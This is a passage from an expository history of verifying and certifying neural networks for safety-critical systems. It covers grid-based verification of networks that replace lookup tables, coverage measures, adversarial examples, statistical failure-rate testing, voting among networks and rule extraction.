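Like the slow equations that some networks replace, the table gives the assessor a correct answer at every grid point. The assessor can also calculate the table's slopes by subtracting its entries. If the reference were an unknown physical process, the assessor would have to assume a limit on how fast it changes, and a wrong assumption would invalidate the guarantee.

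The number of inputs must also be small. Tables grow with the number of inputs just as test grids do, so any function that engineers had managed to store in a table could probably be tested on a grid. The grid method works best on problems that engineers could already solve without a network, where the network's main benefit is saving memory.

Finally, aviation authorities already accepted tables. Zakrzewski argued that a network that always stays within a small distance of a certified table should be as certifiable as the table. Nabney and colleagues had asked for careful records of how developers trained a network, but on this view the training process does not matter, because a network that provably matches a trusted reference can be safe to use even if it was trained on poor data. The argument seems right for networks that have such a reference, but it does not extend to a network like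 Questar, where the data is the only description of the task.

Zakrzewski published the method for networks that replace large tables in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), then extended it to networks that estimate a quantity from noisy sensors in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002). In the patent's example, five numbers describe the state of the tank: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. A simulation calculates the sensor readings for each state, including pressures and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses.

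The assessor lays the grid over the five state variables instead of the sensor readings. A tank with twelve sensors needs only a five-dimensional grid, because the readings are not independent. Sensor noise then changes the network's output by at most the network's growth rate times the largest possible noise.

These guarantees hold only relative to the simulation. If the simulation describes the tank badly, the network will pass every test and still be wrong in flight. Zakrzewski suggested increasing the noise limits to cover the difference between the simulation and the real tank, and accepted that the simulation might also need certification, along with the physical sensors.

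Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, applied the approach to polynomial networks, whose units compute polynomials instead of tanh. The slope of a tanh unit is bounded for all inputs, but a polynomial can get steeper without limit, so its Lipschitz constant exists only over a bounded region. Hull et al. obtained guaranteed bounds on the output and error of multilayer networks that replaced lookup tables. Their methods formed the basis of a software tool that was going through FAA qualification, which is a step towards practical use but is separate from approving a network for flight.

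The method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, wrote that a typical grid for fuel gauging has 10⁶ to 10⁷ points. Assuming 20 intervals per axis and 20 million evaluations a second, he calculated that testing would take just under ten days for ten inputs and over four hundred billion years for twenty. A network that uses past values can easily have that many inputs. For example, one that reads four signals, each at the present moment and at four earlier ones, has 20. For these cases he turned to random sampling, which avoids the growth in the number of evaluations but gives a probability of failure instead of a guarantee.

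The same task arose again in the 2010s with ACAS Xu, a system the FAA was developing to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Katz (2018) reports in *Verification of ML* that neural networks reduced the system's lookup table from 2 GB to 3 MB. In simulations, a network had performed about as well as a collision avoidance table, but *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* notes that simulations are not exhaustive. According to *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, such networks cannot be certified for aircraft use without exhaustive verification.

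The grid method was harder to apply to ACAS Xu than to a fuel gauge. The ACAS Xu networks have several layers, so the product of the layers' growth rates is likely to be far above the network's true growth rate. The networks also choose advice, such as "strong left" or "weak right", by comparing scores. Each score can change by up to Lh/2 between a test point and the edge of the surrounding cell, so the gap between two scores can change by up to Lh. A test settles the advice for the whole cell only if the best score leads by more than Lh. This lead shrinks to zero at the boundary between two pieces of advice, so no grid is fine enough to settle every cell near the boundary.

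### Why code coverage says almost nothing

Testers of conventional aircraft software had a different way to decide when they had tested enough. DO-178B, which replaced DO-178A in 1992, required them to measure how much of the code their tests had exercised. The required measure depended on how serious a failure would be:

- Statement coverage, for software whose failure could be major: the tests execute every statement.
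- Decision coverage, for hazardous failures: in addition, every decision in the code comes out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for catastrophic failures: in addition, the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds if the landing gear is up and either the altitude or the speed is low. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the first test, the gear is up and only the altitude is low, so the alarm sounds. The second test differs only in that the gear is down, and the alarm is silent, which shows the effect of the gear. The third differs from the first only in that the altitude is not low, and the alarm is again silent, which shows the effect of altitude. The fourth differs from the third only in that the speed is low, and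 the alarm sounds, which shows the effect of speed.

These measures are useful because the decisions in such code correspond to distinctions in the task. If a programmer forgets to check the speed, or adds a check that no requirement mentions, the tests and coverage figures are likely to expose it.

The program for the example network contains no decisions, so a single test at (0.5, 0.5) satisfies all three measures. The same test also satisfies them for the program with the dangerous dip at (0.55, 0.05).

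A program that runs a neural network does contain a few decisions. A loop has to check whether it has processed the last unit, and a library routine for tanh may use different formulas for small and large numbers. But these decisions concern the arithmetic, not the conditions the network must distinguish, such as a cold engine or a sleeping patient. Tests that cover every decision can reveal errors in the general software, but they provide no evidence about the weights.

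### Searching for bad outputs

An assessor can look for inputs that make the network fail, rather than spread tests evenly. In 1989 Linden and Kindermann described a technique for doing this, known as network inversion. It keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a chosen value t.

The search starts from some input x and reduces the error ½[f(x) − t]² by repeating the step

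x ← x − η [f(x) − t] ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes with respect to the inputs and η sets the size of the step. The program that trains the network already calculates slopes by working back through the layers, so inversion needs little new code.

On the example network, an assessor would choose the forbidden value t = −0.1. At (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.76 and the slopes are −0.58 and 1.42, so one step with η = 0.5 leads to about (0.75, −0.11). The second input is outside the permitted range, so the program moves it back to 0. The output at (0.75, 0) is 0, and only a negative x₂, which is not permitted, would lower it further. The search has therefore found the true minimum in one step. The grid proof needed dozens of tests and established only that the minimum is at least about −0.09.

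Still, the search has not proved that 0 is the minimum. With the added dip, a search from the same starting point would take the same step and end at the same place, because the dip has no measurable slope at (0.5, 0.5). Smaller steps and many starting points improve the chances of finding a failure, but a search that finds none may still have missed one. If the search does find a failure, the assessor can confirm it by running the network on that input.

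Robert Marks and his colleagues at the University of Washington developed inversion further during the 1990s. In 1991, Marks, Hwang, Choi and Oh used it to improve training. They searched for inputs that a partly trained classifier placed on the boundary between two classes, asked a reliable source for the correct answers at those points, and trained the network further on the results. An assessor can use the same search to find the inputs that a network classifies least decisively, and then ask an expert whether the boundary is in the right place.

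Many inputs usually give the same output. With two input variables and one output, the solutions typically form a curve, but each search finds only one point on it. Marks's group used evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidates at once, to spread points along such boundaries. The search may also return implausible inputs, such as an engine speed and load that never occur together.

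### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, applied a similar search to image classifiers. They started from an image that the network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. The changes were often too small for a person to see. The researchers found such altered images, which became known as adversarial examples, near practically every image they tried. Many of these examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

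These networks performed well on ordinary test images, so a network could do well on thousands of test points and still fail right next to almost every one of them. Assessors in the 1990s knew in principle that failures could lie between test points, but this was strong evidence that real networks had many such failures.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) attributed the effect largely to the number of inputs. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784. Suppose a unit gives each pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up and the unit's sum shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel and the typical shift is only 0.03. The chance that random signs produce even half the full shift is below 10⁻⁴².

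Random testing around a known image will therefore almost never find the failure that a gradient search finds quickly. Testing on a grid is also impractical, since eleven values per pixel would require about 10⁸¹⁶ tests. Szegedy and colleagues calculated growth limits for each layer of a large network, an approach similar to Zakrzewski's. They noted that small limits would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that any exist.

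The discovery matters less for a fuel gauge with three inputs, where few small changes can add up and a grid test is feasible. Even for images, ordinary sensor noise may almost never cause a failure that requires a precise pattern across hundreds of pixels. Such a failure becomes a practical danger if someone creates the pattern deliberately, or if natural changes such as fog push the input in a harmful direction. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), the discovery revived interest in rigorous verification, a field whose first attempts included Zakrzewski's work.

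### Coverage measures made for networks

Researchers also tried to define a meaningful coverage measure for neural networks. By the 2010s most networks used units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and pass the sum on when it is positive. Such a unit is either off or on, much like a decision in a program. In 2017 Pei and colleagues, in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test switches on. They found that running a network on a handful of ordinary inputs could execute all of its code while activating only a minority of its units. Other researchers then proposed stricter measures, including a version of MC/DC for pairs of units in neighbouring layers. Zhang and Li found that test completeness was one of five main themes in the literature from 2011 to 2018.

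Neuron coverage distinguishes between test sets that have the same code coverage. But an active unit does not correspond to a requirement the way a landing-gear check in code does. A unit can also be active in two tests and contribute to a correct answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. Testing every combination of active and inactive units is infeasible, since 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

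In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified programs that generate adversarial examples so that the resulting tests would also activate more units. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected faults, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular wrong answers. An assessor who stopped testing because coverage was high could therefore end up with a worse set of tests than one who ignored coverage.

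## Estimating the failure rate statistically

When a network has too many inputs to test on a grid, an assessor can pick the test inputs at random, as Zakrzewski did. The results can support a statement such as "with 99% confidence, the network fails on fewer than one input in 1,000". The targets in IEC 61508 are also failure probabilities, so such statements seem to be the right kind of evidence for meeting them.

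### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. An assessor draws N test inputs independently from the operational profile, the probability distribution of those inputs, and the network passes every test. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were ε or more, this would happen with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The assessor decides on an acceptable risk δ of passing a network that bad, and requires

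(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, this is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is 4.605.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 8,800 years |

The number of network inputs does not appear in the formula. At 10,000 tests a second, 4,603 random tests take about half a second, whether the network has two inputs or 20.

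The output of the example network with the added dip falls below −0.1 on about 0.027% of the square, in a region that the 121-point grid missed. If all inputs in the square are equally likely, 4,603 random tests have a 72% chance of hitting that region. In the other 28% of cases, the assessor correctly concludes that the failure probability is below 0.1%, but does not learn that the network has a dangerous fault.

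The 99% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the network. A network that fails on at least one input in 1,000 will pass at most 1% of the time. But if nearly all the networks that developers submit are that bad, many of those that pass will be too.

An assessor can plan to allow one failure, since about 6,600 tests with no more than one failure support the same claim as 4,603 with none. However, developers normally retrain a network after it fails, which can change its output for any input, so the testing has to start again.

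Tests on this scale are practical for systems that act on demand. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that such a test was completed for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, though the regulator accepted 10⁻³.

An annex to IEC 61508 gives similar figures. For SIL 3, which allows failure probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, it lists 46,000 demands rather than 4,600, because its figure is based on the strict end of the range. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce these figures but reject the method for most software, because the formula requires every test to have the same chance of failure, regardless of earlier tests. They give the example of a program that adds one to a counter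 each time it runs and fails when the counter overflows, so it could pass 65,535 tests and fail the next. A fixed feed-forward network stores nothing between calculations, so this objection applies to the software around the network but not to the network itself.

### Why testing could not reach 10⁻⁹

Civil aircraft need far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. A single failure also gives a poor estimate of the rate. By the formula above, 99% confidence that the rate is this low requires 4.6 × 10¹⁰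 hours without failure.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also converted the target to a failure probability per input. A system that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so each input can fail with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵

Developers had hoped to avoid such long tests by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs, then projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, which nobody could check, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

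Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely receives inputs. If it receives one a day and each takes 0.1 seconds to test, the expected wait for a failure in Butler and Finelli's calculation falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli expected that checking each answer would often take longer than computing it.

### What a record without failures supports

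Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after seeing no failures at all. They used Bayes' rule, which updates a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Their observer knows nothing about the system and starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

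t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An observer can claim an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure only after watching the system run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief, but almost all of the final confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test. In one example, the system must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In the two cases that Littlewood and Strigini calculate, an observer who accepts the system after the test must already have given it a 46% or a 50% chance before the test began.

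Such a belief could come from the developer's record of past successes. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of a bad system is still one in twelve, and most developers could not show that their ten earlier systems were reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that a good record plus a long test justifies more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement. Proofs had weaknesses too, since a proof may contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

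Both papers concern complex software in general rather than neural networks specifically, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that equally complex hardware would be just as hard to validate. The lack of statistical evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is therefore no reason to prefer a conventional program to a network. The program's advantage comes from other evidence, such as code that reviewers can read and trace to requirements.

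A small network may be easier to assess than conventional software in one respect. Littlewood and Strigini blamed part of the problem on software being discontinuous, so that correct behaviour at one input implies nothing about behaviour at the next. The output of an MLP changes smoothly with its input, and Zakrzewski's grid method relies on this smoothness.

Littlewood and Strigini advised engineers to design systems that do not need such reliable software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed. Littlewood and Strigini called aviation's reliance on development standards "some other, insufficient method of certification".

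### Random sampling in control engineering

Control engineers could often use more modest probabilities. A controller has to keep working when the real machine differs from the model, for example when an aircraft is heavier than expected or a valve responds slowly. Many exact versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case without computing time growing explosively. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, showed that the computing time becomes manageable if engineers accept high confidence in a conclusion instead of a guarantee.

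A year later Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, gave explicit sample sizes. Suppose an aircraft model has twelve uncertain quantities. A grid with 11 values of each has about 3 × 10¹² points. Instead of simulating the controller at every point, an engineer can simulate it on 4,603 random combinations and note the largest deviation from the intended flight path. With 99% confidence, fewer than one combination in 1,000 would produce a larger deviation. The reasoning is the same as for failure-free tests, because this conclusion would be wrong only if all 4,603 draws missed the worst 0.1% of combinations.

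The sample size is so small because the engineer asks only how rare the worse cases are. Estimating an unknown failure probability to within 0.001 takes far more samples, 2.6 million by a standard bound, ln(2/δ)/2ε². The sample also doesn't show how bad the rare cases can be. If 4,603 random tests of the example network miss the dip, the lowest output observed is just above zero, while the true minimum is about −0.93.

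These sample sizes apply to a controller that the engineer chose before sampling. If the engineer instead tries 1,000 controllers on the same sample and keeps one that passes, a bad controller is more likely to be accepted by luck. To keep the total risk of accepting a bad controller at 1%, the risk for each one has to be 0.001%, which raises the number of samples from 4,603 to about 11,500. That increase is modest for 1,000 candidates, but a controller with continuously adjustable settings has infinitely many possible versions. *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory* (Vidyasagar, 2001) handles this case with statistical learning theory, which others had already applied to the training of neural networks.

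### Bounds from learning theory

Training a network also means choosing among infinitely many candidates, one for each setting of the weights. Good results on the training data could be luck unless the number of candidates that behave differently is limited. Learning theory measures this variety with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the network can sort into two classes in every possible way by changing its weights.

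For example, a single unit with two inputs might output 1 on one side of a straight line and −1 on the other. It can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but it cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a square, for instance, no line puts two opposite corners on one side and the remaining two on the other. The VC dimension is therefore three, which is also the number of weights, counting the constant.

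Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks built from such threshold units. They showed that a network with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN). They then proved the following result. Suppose the developer trains the network on m random examples, with

m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

and it classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them correctly. Then its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W).

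The formula can be checked by following the proof. The network can sort 2m inputs in at most (2eNm/W)^W ways. The proof multiplies this number by 8e^(−εm/16) to bound the chance that any network with an error rate above ε does so well on the training data. With the stated m, the product comes to

8 [eε ln(32N/ε) / 16N]^W

When N is at least 2 and ε is at most ½, the expression in brackets is at most 0.21. This is less than e^(−1.5), which is about 0.22, so the stated confidence is correct.

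A network with 25 inputs, 37 hidden units and one output has 1,000 weights, including the constants, and 38 units. For ε = 1%, the formula gives

m ≥ 3,200,000 × ln(121,600) ≈ 37 million

Baum and Haussler noted that their result reduces to W/ε without the constants and the logarithm. Paven later quoted this rule of thumb. The table compares the full result and the rule of thumb with the number of fresh tests needed to check a finished network.

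| Error rate | Rule of thumb | Baum and Haussler | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 3.0 million | 44 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 37 million | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 450 million | 4,603 |

The rule of thumb seemed to work fairly well in practice, but it comes with no guarantee. Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and did not know whether the logarithm was necessary. They also proved a lower bound, which implies that for this network and a 1% error rate, any training method given fewer than about 2,800 examples will sometimes fail on some distributions. In theory, the worst-case requirement therefore lies between about 2,800 and 37 million examples.

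Part of this gap arises because the theory has to cover every possible distribution of examples and every way of choosing the weights. In practice, networks often did well with fewer training examples than weights. Bartlett (1996) offered an explanation in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important…*. If the absolute values of the weights going into each unit add up to at most A, the number of examples needed depends on A, not on the number of units. Small weights keep the output from changing sharply, so the network cannot fit arbitrary labels with a clear margin.

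This result supported weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights, but the required number of examples was still too high for an assessor. For a network with one hidden layer, that number grows roughly as A⁶/ε², so doubling A multiplies it by 64. The constants are also large. Bartlett's main theorem limits how far the error rate can exceed the proportion of training examples that the network gets wrong or classifies without a clear margin. Limiting that excess to 1% with 99% confidence requires about 15 million examples, even for the simplest class of functions the theorem covers.

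Neither result was much use for certification, because an assessor can get the same assurance far more easily by testing the network on data held back from training. A developer with 37 million examples could set aside 459 for a final test and, if the network passed them all, could claim the same error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. Learning theory is more useful for explaining why training works at all and for choosing between network designs.

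### Voting among networks

If one network is not reliable enough, a majority vote among three might be. For example, if three networks each failed independently on one input in 1,000, the majority would be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Partridge and Yates pursued this idea in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996). They trained more networks than they needed, varied how they produced them, and selected a set that worked well together.

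Programmers had already tried the same approach with conventional software. Knight and Leveson obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million test inputs. On average, a single version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups of three did worse than some single versions. Daniels and Tudor quote a more cautious analysis of the same experiment, which found an average improvement of five to nine times.

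These gains are useful, but much smaller than independence would give. Knight and Leveson found far more coincident failures than chance could explain. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why separately developed versions do not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and another version is more likely to fail on it too.

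Networks that share training data are likely to have the same problem. Suppose 99% of inputs lie where data is plentiful, and each network fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% lie in a gap in the data, where each network has a 50% chance of failing. A single network then fails on 0.6% of all inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among three networks would fail on 0.01%. The vote actually fails on 0.5%, because it removes nearly all the failures where data is plentiful but is still wrong half the time in the gap.

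A better approach is to make the networks differ in which inputs they are likely to get wrong, for example by training them on data from different sensors. Developers can also estimate how hard a test input is by retraining a small network 100 times from different random starts, which takes little computing time, and measuring the share of those networks that fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues considered it impractical to measure difficulty for ordinary programs, because many would have to be written separately. The estimates show where voting is unlikely to help, at least for inputs with known answers.

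Even with well-chosen networks, nobody can show by testing that their failures are independent enough to meet a target of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. If coincident failures instead occurred once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely find none, and the testers might accept a system several hundred times less reliable than they believed. An assessor can test the voting system as a whole, but that takes as many tests as testing a single network against the same target.

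### Whether the tests match the conditions of use

The test bound and the learning-theory bounds both assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions be identical, not merely similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If this combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

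Tests still limit the failure probability in use if no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure probability in use is then at most c times as high as in the tests. In the earlier example of the delivery van, cold engines made up 10% of the tests but 50% of the operation, so c is 5. Passing 4,603 tests then supports a failure probability of at most 0.5%, instead of 0.1%.

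But c has no limit if a situation is missing from the tests. If 1% of operation involves such a situation, the network might fail every time it arises, and no number of other tests can bring the bound below 1%. A claim of 10⁻⁹ therefore requires evidence that missing situations make up less than 10⁻⁹ of operation. To show from random records alone that even one situation is that rare, an assessor would need 4.6 × 10⁹ records without it. A simulator can produce billions of inputs, but only in proportions that its designers chose.

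Control engineers faced the same difficulty because they often knew the range of an uncertain quantity but not its distribution. Bai, Tempo and Fu studied the choice of distribution in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. This choice can greatly change the failure rate. In the example network, the dip causes a failure on 0.027% of inputs if all inputs are equally likely, but the failure rate is at least 10% if a plant spends a tenth of its time at the setting where the dip lies.

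Running many copies at once can also give a misleading sample. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Even if the network is fixed, the engine it controls wears with use, so a million one-hour runs on new engines would include no readings from a worn one.

The assessor also has to recognise every failure. If the checks catch only half of the wrong outputs, 4,603 tests with no detected failures support a failure probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. For a task like scoring sleep, where experts often disagree, it may be unclear which outputs are wrong.

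### Cheaper tests and stronger starting beliefs

Faster computers have removed one of the obstacles that Butler and Finelli described, at least for small networks. To support their target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input with 99% confidence, a network has to pass 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tests. At the 20 million evaluations a second that Zakrzewski assumed in 2004, this would take one computer 2.6 years, or a thousand computers about a day. But at ten inputs a second, collecting that many inputs in flight would take five million years, so practically all of them would have to come from a simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that much longer tests had become feasible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the way it checks the answers could be trusted. They also rejected the common view that they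 had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence.

The old arithmetic still applies to systems that operate in the real world. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, its developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Any software update in that time would restart the count unless the developer could show that the change did not matter, and developers retrain learned systems often.

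Conservative Bayesian methods offer a way to get more out of each test. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work from 2013 that combines test results with evidence that a system has no faults at all. In a simple version, the assessor is confident to a degree θ that the system never fails, and makes no assumption about how often it fails otherwise. After n tests without failure, the probability that it fails on the next input is at most about

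(1 − θ) / (θen)

where e is 2.718. With 90% confidence that the system is perfect and 4,603 tests, the bound is 9 × 10⁻⁶. About 41 million tests bring it down to 10⁻⁹. This is a weaker claim than the one that takes 4.6 billion tests, because it averages over the assessor's uncertainty and leaves a small chance of a much higher failure rate. But it shows how much a justified belief in perfection is worth.

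It is hard to justify 90% confidence that a system is perfect. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is better evidence that a system is perfect than that it has any particular failure rate. Adversarial examples make such confidence hard to defend for a trained image classifier, but a mathematical proof could provide it for a small network with a simple limit on its output.

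## Proving properties of a trained network

A proof covers every input in a region, including those that no test would reach. But for most of the 1990s, researchers who wanted to look inside a trained network tried to translate it into readable if-then rules rather than prove anything about it. They called this work rule extraction. If the rules behave like the network, an assessor can review them much as they would review the logic of an ordinary program.

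### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with networks that were easier to interpret than most. They took rough rules from the biological literature, built a network whose units corresponded to the rules, and trained it on examples to correct the rules. One task was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start gene expression. The network had 228 binary inputs and about 3,000 connections.

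They assumed that each unit in the trained network was almost fully on or almost fully off. A unit is then on when the weights of its active connections add up to more than a threshold. The obvious way to describe it is to list every combination of inputs that exceeds the threshold, but the list can be enormous. A unit that switches on when any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are on needs 184,756 separate rules. A single rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true" describes the same unit, and Towell and Shavlik searched for such rules in six steps:

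1. Group the connections into each unit by weight, so that similar weights end up together.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on, or that no training example needs for a correct answer.
4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights held fixed, to repair the damage done so far.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
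6. Where possible, simplify it to M-of-N rules without weights.

In one example, a unit has seven connections, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one large connection and all four small ones fall short at 10.5, while two large ones exceed it at 12.2. The small connections therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "2 of 3", meaning that at least two of the three large connections must be active.

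The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. On the training examples, fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for a second task, finding the points where cells cut unneeded sections out of a DNA sequence. But on examples the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task.

This hardly mattered to Towell and Shavlik, who wanted accurate rules. In the second task, the rules were even slightly more accurate than the network on new examples, though the difference was not statistically significant. But an assessor has a serious problem, because the rules leave out most of the mistakes the assessor is trying to find. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, added that the method changes the network by an unmeasured amount while extracting the rules, so the rules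 are not guaranteed to have any relationship to the original network.

### Growing a decision tree from queries

Most extraction methods of the time needed a special type of network or a special way of training it. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a few years later, needs only the network's answers. It builds a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads from the inputs to a class:

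1. Run the network on the training examples and record its answers, which replace the original labels.
2. Choose the unfinished branch where more questions could improve fidelity most. The score of a branch is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Collect at least 1,000 inputs that reach this branch. If there are too few training examples, generate more at random and ask the network to classify them.
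4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question.
5. End the branch if the network seems to give nearly all the inputs that reach it the same class. Otherwise, return to step 2, and stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

For example, a branch that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

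Step 3 deals with a weakness of ordinary decision trees, which have fewer examples to work with as the branches multiply. But TREPAN draws each input variable separately, so the inputs it generates may combine values in ways that never occur in practice.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples that neither the network nor the tree had seen:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
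|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees had only about ten questions each, and in all four tasks they were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

### Why high fidelity does not verify the network

Even if an assessor proves that an extracted tree never gives a dangerous answer, the network can still give one wherever the two disagree. At a fidelity of 95.9%, the best result in the table, they disagree on 4.1% of inputs. If the network's answers to all of those inputs were dangerous, it would meet only the target for SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508.

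A branch that ends in "safe" can still include inputs that the network classifies differently. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, TREPAN can end a branch once it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of the inputs there the same class.

Higher fidelity reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the example network includes the narrow dip from the section on testing, the rule "the output is never below −0.1" is false, even though it agrees with the network on more than 99.9% of inputs.

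Fidelity is also estimated from a sample. Testing the network itself the same number of times without a failure would support an equally strong claim about how often it fails. Extracted rules may still help an assessor find problems, such as a network's reliance on an irrelevant input.

A developer could also install the tree and discard the network. The assessor would then review the function that the system runs, and the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer matter. In Craven and Shavlik's tasks, this would reduce accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. That loss seems acceptable in a safety-critical system, as long as the tree is accurate enough for the job.

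Some later researchers looked for rules with a guaranteed connection to the network. For example, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) describes its approach as sound. A sound method never declares a false property proved, and one that is also complete can prove every true property.

### Interval analysis of the example network

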